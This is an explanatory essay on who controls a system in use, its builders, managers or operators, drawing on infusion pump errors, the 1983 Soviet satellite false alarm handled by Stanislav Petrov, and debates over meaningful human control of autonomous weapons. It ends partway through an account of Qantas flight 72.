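# Who controls a system in use: those who build it or those who operate it

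## What it means to control a system in use

When an organisation puts a machine or a program to work, several groups of people have a hand in what it then does. Builders design, program, train or maintain it: engineers, software developers, suppliers. Managers, or in an army commanders, decide whether it runs, where, and under what rules, without designing it or working it themselves. Operators run or supervise it in use. A pilot is an operator, and so is a clerk with a scoring program, or the Soviet duty officer who in September 1983 had to judge whether a warning of American missiles was real. (In the AI industry "operator" often means a business customer that builds on a company's model. That is a different sense of the word.)

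Controlling a system in use means being able to change what it does. People disagree about whether its builders or its operators have that ability, and about whether the same group has a duty to answer for harm.

A hospital infusion pump shows all three on a small scale. The pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body in controlled amounts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, explains in its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) that a trained user programs the rate and duration through built-in software. A manufacturer wrote that software, the hospital's managers chose the pump, and a nurse enters the settings.

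### Four powers of control

Control over the pump divides into four powers, and different people can hold each.

1. *The power to design the system.* The manufacturer decides what the screen shows, which entries the software accepts and when an alarm sounds. Its mistakes reach every hospital that buys the pump. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, and linked many of them to poor design and engineering. Some of these flaws did harm directly. Others led users into error, such as a screen that left it unclear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms.
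2. *The power to decide on its use.* FDA's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies for Facility Administrators and Managers* gives a fair picture of this share: research the pumps before buying, train the staff, write the rules on double-checking, act on recalls. On newer "smart" pumps the hospital also sets dose limits for each drug. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, describes two kinds of limit in *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021). A soft stop is a warning that the nurse can confirm and pass. A hard stop forces the nurse either to enter a new value or to leave the drug library and run the pump without its dose checks.
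3. *The power to intervene in a particular case.* This is mostly the nurse's. FDA's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies for Clinicians* advises nurses and doctors to verify the rate, watch the patient for signs of too much or too little drug, clamp the tubing if a failed pump puts a vulnerable patient at risk, and take a faulty pump out of service. When an operator rejects or stops what a system proposes or does, that is an override.
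4. *The power to change the system once it is in use.* Here the hospital and the manufacturer both have a part. Hospital staff can revise the dose limits, though the Joint Commission advises them to work closely with the vendor when they do. Hospital engineers maintain the pumps and keep track of software versions. For useful logs after a fault, and for the remedy in a recall, they have to go to the manufacturer, as FDA's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies for Clinical and Biomedical Engineers* makes plain.

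These powers depend on one another. A hospital committee chooses the limit for a hard stop, the manufacturer's software enforces it, and the nurse is bound by it only to the extent that the software leaves no way around it. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to who designs the system and who operates it, since the pharmacist who sets the dose limit is doing design work.

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, divides control differently, following an autonomous weapon through design and development, operational planning, and the engagement itself. She imagines a drone that asks for permission to strike a vehicle, gets no answer while the operator deliberates, and fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. She thinks it is wrong to ask only whether the operator had control, since developers set the limits of the drone's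 behaviour and a planner authorised it to strike in that area. Her stages roughly match the powers to design, to decide on use and to intervene, but they leave out the power to change a weapon already in the field, which matters a good deal for software.

### Control, responsibility and blame

Whoever could have changed an outcome had control over it, and this is a matter of fact. Deciding who is responsible for the outcome, in the sense that they ought to answer for it, takes judgement. Blame comes afterwards, when an employer, a court or the public makes somebody answer for it. People often confuse control, responsibility and blame because the three often occur together.

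A software fault called "key bounce", in which a pump registers a single keystroke as several, shows how control, responsibility and blame differ. In a case from the FDA's archived *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, a nurse enters 10 millilitres an hour and the pump registers 100. The builder's mistake causes the tenfold rate, but the nurse could still catch it by reading the display, so the nurse has some control and arguably some responsibility. If the manufacturer had already recalled the pump and a manager failed to act on the notice, the manager shares the responsibility. The hospital could settle the blame by dismissing the nurse without resolving who was responsible.

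Real cases are less clear-cut. On 31 July 2006 a 43-year-old woman at a Canadian cancer clinic began an infusion of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, that should have lasted four days. The bag was empty after four hours, and she died three weeks later. ISMP Canada, a non-profit medication safety organisation, reconstructed the events in its *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007). The doctor's order gave a total dose, so the nurse had to work out the hourly rate by dividing the dose by four days, by 24 hours, and by the concentration of the drug. The nurse left out the division by 24 and got 28.8 millilitres an hour instead of 1.2. The pharmacy's label seemed to confirm the error because it displayed the volume per 24 hours prominently and put the hourly rate in brackets. A second nurse, on the way to another task and without a calculator, checked the sum mentally and on a scrap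 of paper, and agreed. The pump had no safeguard against an excessive rate and did not show how long the infusion would last.

Either nurse could have prevented the overdose, so in that sense both had control. ISMP Canada nonetheless counted 16 causal factors, including the wording of the order, the label, the workload and the pump, and took the view that the underlying causes of such incidents typically lie beyond any individual's control. In a later test, five nurses from the same hospital tried to program the same pump and three entered wrong data, according to *Example of the infusion pump*, an online account of the case. The test was small, but it gives ISMP Canada's view some support, because errors by three of the five nurses are hard to blame on one person's carelessness.

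The nurse who had programmed the pump asked to speak to the patient and apologise. The patient, who still felt well the next morning, sent word not to worry about it.

### When control is meaningful

A person can sit at the controls and decide very little. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, gave this worry its best-known name. In April 2013 Article 36, a British group that works on weapons policy and law, published *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of UK government policy. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. A Ministry of Defence doctrine note of 2011, however, had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors as a small technical step, and one that could be entirely legal. Article 36 pointed out that some human being sets some of the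 parameters of any weapon, so that a bare promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing. It asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase that Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, credits to the group's Richard Moyes. Article 36 gave it three elements:

- *Information.* The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reasons for treating an object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
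- *Action.* A human operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
- *Accountability.* Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

Trabucco objects to all of them. She argues that the law of armed conflict already requires the information, that having a human approve every attack sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that accountability comes too late to affect how the weapon performs. Her point about speed identifies a drawback of human approval, but it doesn't show that control exists without that approval. Her point about accountability is stronger, and it is a good reason to distinguish responsibility from control. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, agree that accountability comes afterwards, but add that people who expect to answer for a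 result adjust their conduct in advance. They are probably right, but expecting to be held accountable doesn't help an operator who has no means of stopping the machine.

A more general test, which applies to hospitals as well as armies, is whether a person has the information, time, means and authority to significantly affect what the system does. Roff and Moyes similarly call for accurate information and a capacity for timely intervention, where "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days.

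The Canadian case shows how control fails when one of these conditions is missing. The second nurse had the authority and the means to refuse, but had little time and a misleading label to go by. The doctor on call that evening knew what had happened and had the authority to treat it, but lacked the means because fluorouracil overdose had no antidote. A hospital engineer who found the fault in a pump's code and knew how to correct it would lack the authority, because only the manufacturer may change the code. Philosophers have since proposed stricter conditions called tracking, which concerns the human reasons a system responds to, and tracing, which concerns the people to whom its conduct can be traced back.

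Diplomats have moved away from the phrase. The US Department of Defense prefers "appropriate" levels of human judgment, and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons now use "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood regards as more a new label than a new idea. The talks have not yet produced a treaty. In November 2026, a review conference in Geneva agreed to continue them for two more years without deciding whether any new rules would be legally binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

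### In, on and out of the loop

Another common vocabulary describes where a person stands in relation to the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines the terms for robotic weapons. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it does both by itself under the eye of an operator who can override it. With the human *out* of the loop, it does both with no human input at all. (Wood and others write "off the loop" for a system that nobody can guide or override after its release.)

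The pump fits the scheme well enough. A nurse programming it is in the loop, because nothing flows without a command. During an infusion on the ward, the nurse is on the loop. Once the Canadian patient had left the clinic with a portable pump, no clinician was watching, so the staff were in practice out of the loop.

These terms specify a person's position but not how much the person can do from it. Human Rights Watch acknowledges this by counting a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is too limited to matter, even if someone is formally on the loop. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) makes the same point about people in the loop, using the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else.

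The reverse case is harder. Article 36 also describes sensor-fused munitions, which search an area for a pattern, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and strike the first object that matches, which might be a tractor or a school bus. Nobody can choose the target after launch, but a commander has already chosen the area and the time, and a programmer has chosen the pattern. Article 36 allows that the commander can be expected to know what is in the area if it is small and the time is short. Wood goes further and argues that control exercised wholly in advance can be enough. He compares it to setting a thermostat, which remains under the control of the person who set it even if that person forgot that a colleague with a medical condition was coming and would need a warmer room. Wood sees this as a failure of forethought rather than a loss of control. How far the comparison applies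 to a battlefield depends on how well anyone can foresee what the weapon will encounter.

### One employer or two

Builders and operators sometimes share an employer, as when a hospital pharmacy designs the labels that the hospital's nurses read. In other cases only a contract connects them, as with the hospital and the pump's manufacturer. The difference affects how quickly anyone can fix a fault.

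After the death in 2006, the clinic's leaders immediately removed the 24-hour figure from the label, added a brightly coloured second label with the numbers needed to program the pump, and had patients stay for an hour so that a nurse could make a third check. They could order these changes because the pharmacists and nurses worked for them. Another company made the pump, and ISMP Canada could only recommend that pumps have built-in limits. Even with a shared employer, the clinic's pharmacy staff had not known how the pump worked and had taken no part in evaluating it, which is one reason their original label suited it so badly.

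A contract also complicates responsibility. Each side can blame the other, and the party that must pay for an accident under the contract may not be the one that could have prevented it.

### Four answers

There are four main views on who controls a system in use. The first is that operators do, because only they can refuse in a particular case. The second is that builders do, because their choices determine in advance what an operator can see and do. The third is that managers and commanders do, because they decide whether, where, and under what rules the system runs. The fourth is that all of these people share control, sometimes so widely that no one has enough of it to be responsible for the result.

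## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was a builder of the system as well as an operator, because he spent most of his working days on its software, and several levels of command stood between him and any decision to fire. Since the story became public in the 1990s, however, he has often been called the man who saved the world, as if he were only an operator who had control of the system and used it well.

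Very little of what is known about the night comes from documents. Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents virtually nonexistent and relies mostly on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. Petrov is the source for most of what is known about events in the room. He gave his interviews 15 to 30 years later, and they differ on some details.

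### How the satellites detected a launch

The satellite system was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Before it entered service, the Soviet Union depended on radars, most of them near its borders, which could not detect a missile until it had climbed above the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) estimate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the radars gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes to decide what to do, and that satellites able to detect the launch itself might extend this to 30.

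According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), the Kometa institute developed Oko, and the Lavochkin design bureau developed the spacecraft. Each satellite carried an infrared sensor and a telescope with a mirror about 50 cm across. It circled the Earth twice a day on a very elongated orbit, at altitudes from about 600 km to 39,700 km. Near the top of the orbit, far above northern Europe, the American missile fields lay at the very edge of the Earth in the telescope's view, so a rising missile would appear against black space instead of the ground.

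This worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's engine burned out. Each satellite met that condition for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four. The designers planned for nine, mainly so that several could observe the same fields at once and sunlight would be unlikely to blind them all. According to Podvig's list of launches, seven were working in September 1983.

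Viewing the fields edge-on also reduced glare, because light reflected from clouds or snow had to cross a long stretch of air that absorbed much of it before it reached the satellite. Forden and colleagues believe that the designers added a filter that let through only a narrow band of infrared, at either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. The hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in a missile's exhaust radiate strongly in these bands. The same gases, cold in the atmosphere, absorb sunlight in these bands, so the Earth looks dark. But the air also hid the missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 km at the shorter wavelength or 30 to 40 km at the longer one. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of a missile's flight in return for fewer false alarms.

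Oko's satellites sent essentially all their raw data to the ground, whereas American warning satellites did much of their processing on board. The data went to Serpukhov-15, a secret centre about 70 km southwest of Moscow. A computer there, the M-10, compared each bright spot with the known pattern of a rocket flare and discarded those that did not fit. For each remaining spot, it worked out the type of missile, its course, and where and when it would land. Smaller telescopes on the satellites gave the staff a separate, wide-angle picture, which they used as a secondary check. The computer made the formal assessment, and Oko's designers were proud of having removed people from that step.

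Each alarm carried a grade, and Podvig's 2025 paper gives "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch" as examples. It is less certain how far an alarm then travelled without anyone's approval. Podvig thinks officers at the next command centres may have had to confirm some alarms before passing them on, while the gravest kind went up automatically and the officers' assessments followed. Petrov could not have kept that night's alarm to himself. He told the Danish journalist Anna Libak, in an interview for *Nuclear War* (2004), that his superior at the early-warning headquarters had also received the report automatically. Forden and colleagues think the report may have reached the General Staff, the central command of the armed forces, because Petrov's account suggests that officers there were calling him for information. *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), published by Russia Matters,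 a Harvard website on US-Russian relations, states as fact that it did.

### Sunlight on high cloud

Cosmos 1382 was the satellite covering the American missile fields that night. Forden and colleagues reconstructed its position and found that, at the moment of the alarm, a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, pointed at the sun.

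Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one point. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected concentrated sunlight at the sensor, as mirrors would. If the clouds were high enough, they also lay above most of the air that was supposed to absorb reflected light. The sensor then picked up a bright infrared point where a launch would appear, at a wavelength chosen to detect rocket exhaust. As different clouds caught the sun in turn, the number of apparent launches rose from one to five.

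The clouds are inferred from the geometry, and Forden and colleagues call them a guess. Podvig traces the alarm to software that could not properly handle reflected sunlight. The two explanations are compatible, because sunlight produced the signal and the software should have rejected it. The designers had chosen an edge-on view to keep sunlight out, but in this one alignment it let in a great deal. Geoffrey Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first time the alignment had occurred since Oko went on combat duty in 1982.

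### One launch, then four more

The alarm came while Soviet leaders were seriously worried about a surprise attack. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and NATO was preparing to place new missiles in West Germany.

Petrov sat on an upper floor behind thick glass, looking down on the operations room and its large electronic maps. Before midnight he had noticed on a monitor that the line between day and night ran through the middle of the United States just as Cosmos 1382 came into position. Then a siren went off, a red screen showed "launch", and a light blinked at one of the American bases on the map. The computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Petrov recalled 30 years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, that he sat still for a few seconds.

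Petrov had his crew check the system. They worked through 30 levels, and each report came back correct, he told Moscow News in an interview quoted in The Register's *30 years on*. Meanwhile, specialists watching the satellite's visual picture found no trace of a missile. Petrov had observed many American test launches and knew that a missile should appear as a bright, funnel-shaped streak that grew longer until it passed out of view. The siren sounded again for a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

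Accounts of Petrov's telephone calls conflict. In Libak's version, he rang his superior after all five reports, stammered that it was insane, and was told, "I can see it; take it easy; do your job". He rang again later to report a false alarm. In another version, he had already declared the first launch false when the second appeared. The BBC article says he decided not to report the launches at all, in breach of his instructions, but it also describes him phoning army headquarters to report a malfunction. On the better-supported accounts, the warning went up without him and he sent his own assessment after it, so the popular image of a man who withheld a warning is misleading.

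He had about 8 to 10 minutes to decide and was uncertain throughout. He later put the odds at 50-50. He felt sure only after 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

### An operator who was also a builder

Petrov was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, and according to Russia Matters he spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software. He also took regular 12-hour shifts at the centre to stay familiar with the system, though he told Libak that he was standing in for a friend that evening. He had written the procedure his crew followed during the alarm.

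The reasons Petrov gave only partly support the idea that he recognized the alarm as false because he had helped to make the warning system.

The reason Petrov gave most consistently for doubting the alarm was that five missiles were far too few to start a war. He had heard many times in training that an American attack would be massive, and every other duty officer had presumably had the same training. This reason had nothing to do with software, and he had it only because the false alarm happened to show so few missiles. Forden points out that if the glint had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake. Petrov's best reason for doubt would then have become a reason to believe the alarm, even though he would have had no more real information.

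Any officer on duty would have learned from the observers that the visual picture showed no streak. But the protocol, as the BBC reports it, made the computer's readout decisive and treated the observers as a support service, so an officer who followed it would have had to set their report aside. Knowing how the computer produced its readout probably helped in deciding whether to do so.

(Russia Matters adds that ground radar had detected nothing. This can't have counted for much at the time. Petrov reckoned the missiles would take about 40 minutes to arrive, and the radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, so for the first 25 minutes or so they would have been silent whether the attack was real or not.)

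Other reasons do sound like an engineer's. Petrov thought the abrupt change from light to dark might have upset the satellite's calculations. He was also suspicious of how strong and clear the warning was, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checkpoints before the computer confirmed it, and he was not sure this was possible in the circumstances. And he knew the military had put Oko into service before it was ready. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven had worked for more than 100 days, and the software had had persistent problems.

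He had written the procedure, so he was well placed to judge how much could be concluded when the checks found no fault. The checks tested whether the equipment was working, and as far as anyone knows it was. The sensor had detected real infrared light, and the computer had run its program as written. The mistake was in the program's rule for telling a missile from a reflection, which a test of the equipment would not expose. A builder is less likely than a user to conclude wrongly from "no fault found" that the missiles are real.

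Still, he did not know about the flaw that caused the alarm. Soviet scientists took several years and several thick reports to explain it. His general sense of how rough the system was gave him reason to doubt the alarm, but not enough to identify the fault.

Petrov offered a different explanation in 2013. He said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, while his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed any of them would have passed the alarm on as real. Nine years earlier he had told Libak that it was hard to know whether others would have acted differently. The earlier answer is safer. His knowledge of the software probably made it easier for him to distrust a reading marked "highest", but a single night doesn't provide enough evidence to separate the effect of that knowledge from that of his schooling or temperament.

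### Did he avert a war?

Many accounts assume that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Russia Matters says he had the "ultimate judgment" on whether an attack was under way. The BBC article calls a retaliatory strike almost certain in the climate of 1983. The Register is a little more careful, saying that Petrov had no control over the missiles but that the leadership would most likely have accepted his word.

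All of this depends on the Soviet Union having had a policy of *launch on warning*, which means firing on the strength of sensor data before any enemy warhead has landed. Podvig argues that it had no such policy. In his reconstruction, an alarm had to pass through a series of steps before anyone could fire:

1. The alarm from the satellite centre went to the command centre of the early-warning army, to that of the Air Defence Forces, and to that of the General Staff. These are three levels above Petrov, and officers at each could assess it.
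2. If the General Staff's centre judged the alarm valid, its duty officer set up a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they could issue a *preliminary command*. In peacetime the launch systems were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, and this command brought them into working condition. It did not launch anything.
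4. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, which it expected to come from the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
5. Only then could the leadership order a launch, and it could also choose not to. One Soviet specialist told Podvig that the leaders might have let even a single detonation pass as an accident.

Podvig also explains why the Soviet Union would have accepted such a slow procedure. Its planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose instead to ride out an attack and then retaliate. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so launch on warning would have left its leaders hardly any time to think. Its planners also did not need most of their missiles to survive. One Soviet document assumed that about 15 per cent of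 mobile launchers would survive an attack, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the military began moving towards firing during an attack, but even then the launch order was to wait for detonations.

Others disagree. Bruce Blair (2014), an American specialist on nuclear command, wrote that the Soviets followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, and called the policy accident-prone. Podvig grants that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch based on warning data alone, though he thinks it would have been extremely risky. In 2000, he and his co-authors described the launch arrangements of 1983 as unclear, and these arrangements are still not fully documented.

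Podvig's argument is more convincing, mainly because he draws on people who had worked on the procedure to explain how it worked and why Soviet planners wanted it that way. Oko's design also supports his case somewhat. The system was required mainly to detect a large-scale attack and did not have to catch isolated launches, so a report of five missiles was a weak basis for any drastic step. Nobody can prove that frightened leaders would have followed the procedure. But even if Blair is right, Petrov did not have the final say, because under launch on warning the decision would still have belonged to people far above him. They could compare his report with other information, as American officers did in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

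Petrov's report still mattered. If he had confirmed the attack or kept quiet, the officers above him would have had to reject the alarm without help from the centre whose staff knew the satellites best. They would probably have done so, at the latest when the radars had still detected nothing after half an hour. In the meantime, the leadership might have issued the preliminary command, since Podvig thinks the threshold for doing so was not prohibitively high. That would have readied the Soviet nuclear forces for launch in one of the tensest months of the Cold War, in response to a false alarm caused by sunlight. Petrov made this less likely, which is much less than saving the world, and he never claimed to have done that.

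### Reprimand and repair

The next morning the commander of the missile-defence forces, Yuri Votintsev, praised Petrov and, as Petrov remembered it, promised to recommend him for a medal, but Petrov never received it. Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov ordered an investigation, and the investigators pressed Petrov about the log, which he had not filled in as the regulations required. During the alarm he had been holding an intercom microphone in one hand and a telephone in the other. He was reprimanded for the log but not for his judgement.

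Petrov believed that the commission was looking for a scapegoat. He told Moscow News that if he had received a decoration, "someone would have had to take the rap", above all the developers of the warning system, including eminent academicians with billions in funding. Petrov was an interested party, but his view fits the outcome, since a reprimand over paperwork let the authorities fault the operator without saying publicly that the machine had been wrong.

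The builders also received some blame. A semi-official Russian history mentions a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer over a false alarm. It dates the alarm to July 1983, which may be a mistake for September. If the two alarms are the same, the minister knew the fault lay with the builders. He spoke to the designer in private, while Petrov received an official reprimand.

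Programmers then rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. In the spring of 1984 the Soviet Union also placed a warning satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator, which gave it a second angle on the American fields. Forden and colleagues link this satellite to the false alarm. The timing is consistent with that link, but Podvig records that the Soviet Union had registered the orbital position in 1981, so the alarm may have sped up an existing plan rather than prompted a new one.

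Petrov left the service in 1984 to care for his sick wife. He later worked for a couple of years at Kometa, the institute that had developed Oko.

### Who held the four powers

| Power | Who held it in September 1983 | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| To design the system | Kometa, with the Lavochkin bureau for the spacecraft | They chose the edge-on view and the sensors, and built a system in which a computer decided what counted as a missile. |
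| To decide on its use | The military and political leadership | They put Oko on combat duty in 1982, before it was ready, and set the rules for what would follow an alarm. |
| To intervene in a particular case | Petrov; above him, officers at three command centres; above them, the top leadership | Petrov could declare the alarm false, but could neither hold it back nor launch anything. Officers above him could accept or reject his assessment. Only the leadership could order a launch. |
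| To change the system once in use | Oko's developers and the military's own software staff, including Petrov's department; the leadership for new satellites | They could rewrite the program and add a second viewing angle, but only after the alarm had exposed the fault. |

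## The view that operators hold control

The view that operators control a system in use rests on their power to intervene. Designers and managers do most of their work beforehand, and they have to plan for general cases, such as a typical patient or a likely target. The operator deals with the actual patient or target and is often the only person who can still stop a particular act. On this view, whoever can stop the system at the last moment has the final say, as Petrov is popularly believed to have had.

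*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Defense News, 2026) reports that a human rights commission of the US Congress opened a September 2026 hearing on military AI with an example of such judgement. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, US Army squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A rule written in advance would probably have classed them as a threat. Ellison could judge the situation because he was there in the street, whereas an officer checking a computer's list of targets sees much less. The example therefore supports the judgement of people on the spot, but many operators work far from the scene.

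The laws of war provide another reason. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take all feasible precautions. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), they must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Only someone who is still watching, and can still stop the weapon, is able to do that. (The Protocol addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so commanders have these duties too.)

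### Decisions reserved for the operator

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini develop the argument in most detail in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They want to reserve "control privileges" for human operators, such as the power to approve or veto a target, because they think people have three jobs that a weapon cannot take over.

One job of a weapon's human operator is to act as a fail-safe. Researchers have deliberately fooled image-recognition programs into classifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, mistakes a person would easily avoid. A person could therefore catch some of a weapon's errors even if it made fewer than soldiers do on average. A second job is to be accountable. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge. If a weapon selects a target by itself, the commander, the programmers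 and the manufacturer may all truthfully say that they did not foresee the attack, and a court might have nobody to convict. The third job is to make the moral decision, because respect for human dignity requires that a moral agent, not a machine, decide whether someone dies. Better machines would weaken the fail-safe argument but not the dignity argument.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also explain why a commander's planning cannot replace the operator. They use a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order. Planning can give a commander this control as long as the battlefield resembles the commander's picture of it. Israel's Harpy NG, a munition that can circle for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars,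 may stay in the air long after that picture is out of date. If the enemy moves a mobile radar next to a school, the order to launch no longer has the effect the commander intended, and only someone who can call off the attack could prevent the harm.

They propose if-then rules under which the required control varies by weapon. A rule that a person must approve each shot would forbid systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets and whose autonomy has drawn no challenge in international talks. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates (above all, whether civilians are present) and how it works. Weapons that loiter, learn or move in swarms are harder to predict, so they need more control. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

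| Level | Division of work | Where it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack. | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. | Everywhere |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack. | Against targets that people already chose during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert |
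| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it. | In purely defensive systems that fire only at objects |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation. | Nowhere, unless the limits on time and area are so tight that the choice of target is still traceable to a person |

Levels 1 and 2 are the strict default, and states could allow level 3 or 4 for a weapon only by international agreement. The proposal has become stricter. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), by the same two authors, accepted level 4 for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles. The later version limits level 4 to defences against objects, which excludes an automatic gun that protects a base by shooting at people.

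Armed forces sometimes want this kind of control themselves. An early version of the British Brimstone missile had to find its targets on its own, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

These arguments are about who *ought* to have control. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to guarantee the operator's privileges because engineers can build weapons that don't provide them. Their reason is hard to reconcile with the claim that operators already hold control because of their position. The Brimstone's operators could not choose a target until the air force asked for the change and the manufacturer made it.

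### American policy and the UN talks

US policy names operators alongside commanders. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so in some cases a commander's decision to launch the weapon could be enough. Other clauses support operator control more directly. The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, and the system must provide clear feedback on its status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must act with appropriate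 care and in accordance with the law of war.

The directive's exemptions show more clearly how much the Pentagon relies on operators. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. Weapons under an operator's supervision are exempt from this review if they only defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Part of the reason is surely that these weapons do not target people. But the exemption also depends on an operator's ability to step in during attacks so fast or numerous that the operator has very little time to act.

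This policy may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), dated the order to 5 June and thought it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The update was due by 3 September, but none appears to have been published. The official list of directives from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version in August, and Defense News treated that version as current on 16 September.

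The military's revised doctrine on choosing targets, approved in April 2026, describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. At present, a human initiates these actions. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, the change would be a move down to level 4. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice.

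No treaty settles the matter either. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. In 2018 their expert group agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini note that states have not agreed on what human control consists of. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed formal talks on binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

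The compromise agreed in Geneva that November was a two-year extension. It leaves the experts to recommend whether the instrument they develop should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. For now, national policy mostly determines how much an operator can decide.

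### Qantas flight 72

Airline accidents are a better test of what operators can do, because flight recorders show when the crew acted and how the aircraft responded. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. In its 2011 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the accident to one of the three units that supply the aircraft's computers with flight data. The unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, including some for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

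Pilots of an A330 move a sidestick, and computers move the control surfaces in response, within limits meant to keep the aircraft safe. If the angle of attack becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down before that can happen. Airbus had foreseen that a unit might send the computers false data. When they detected a spike in the data, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted it as real.

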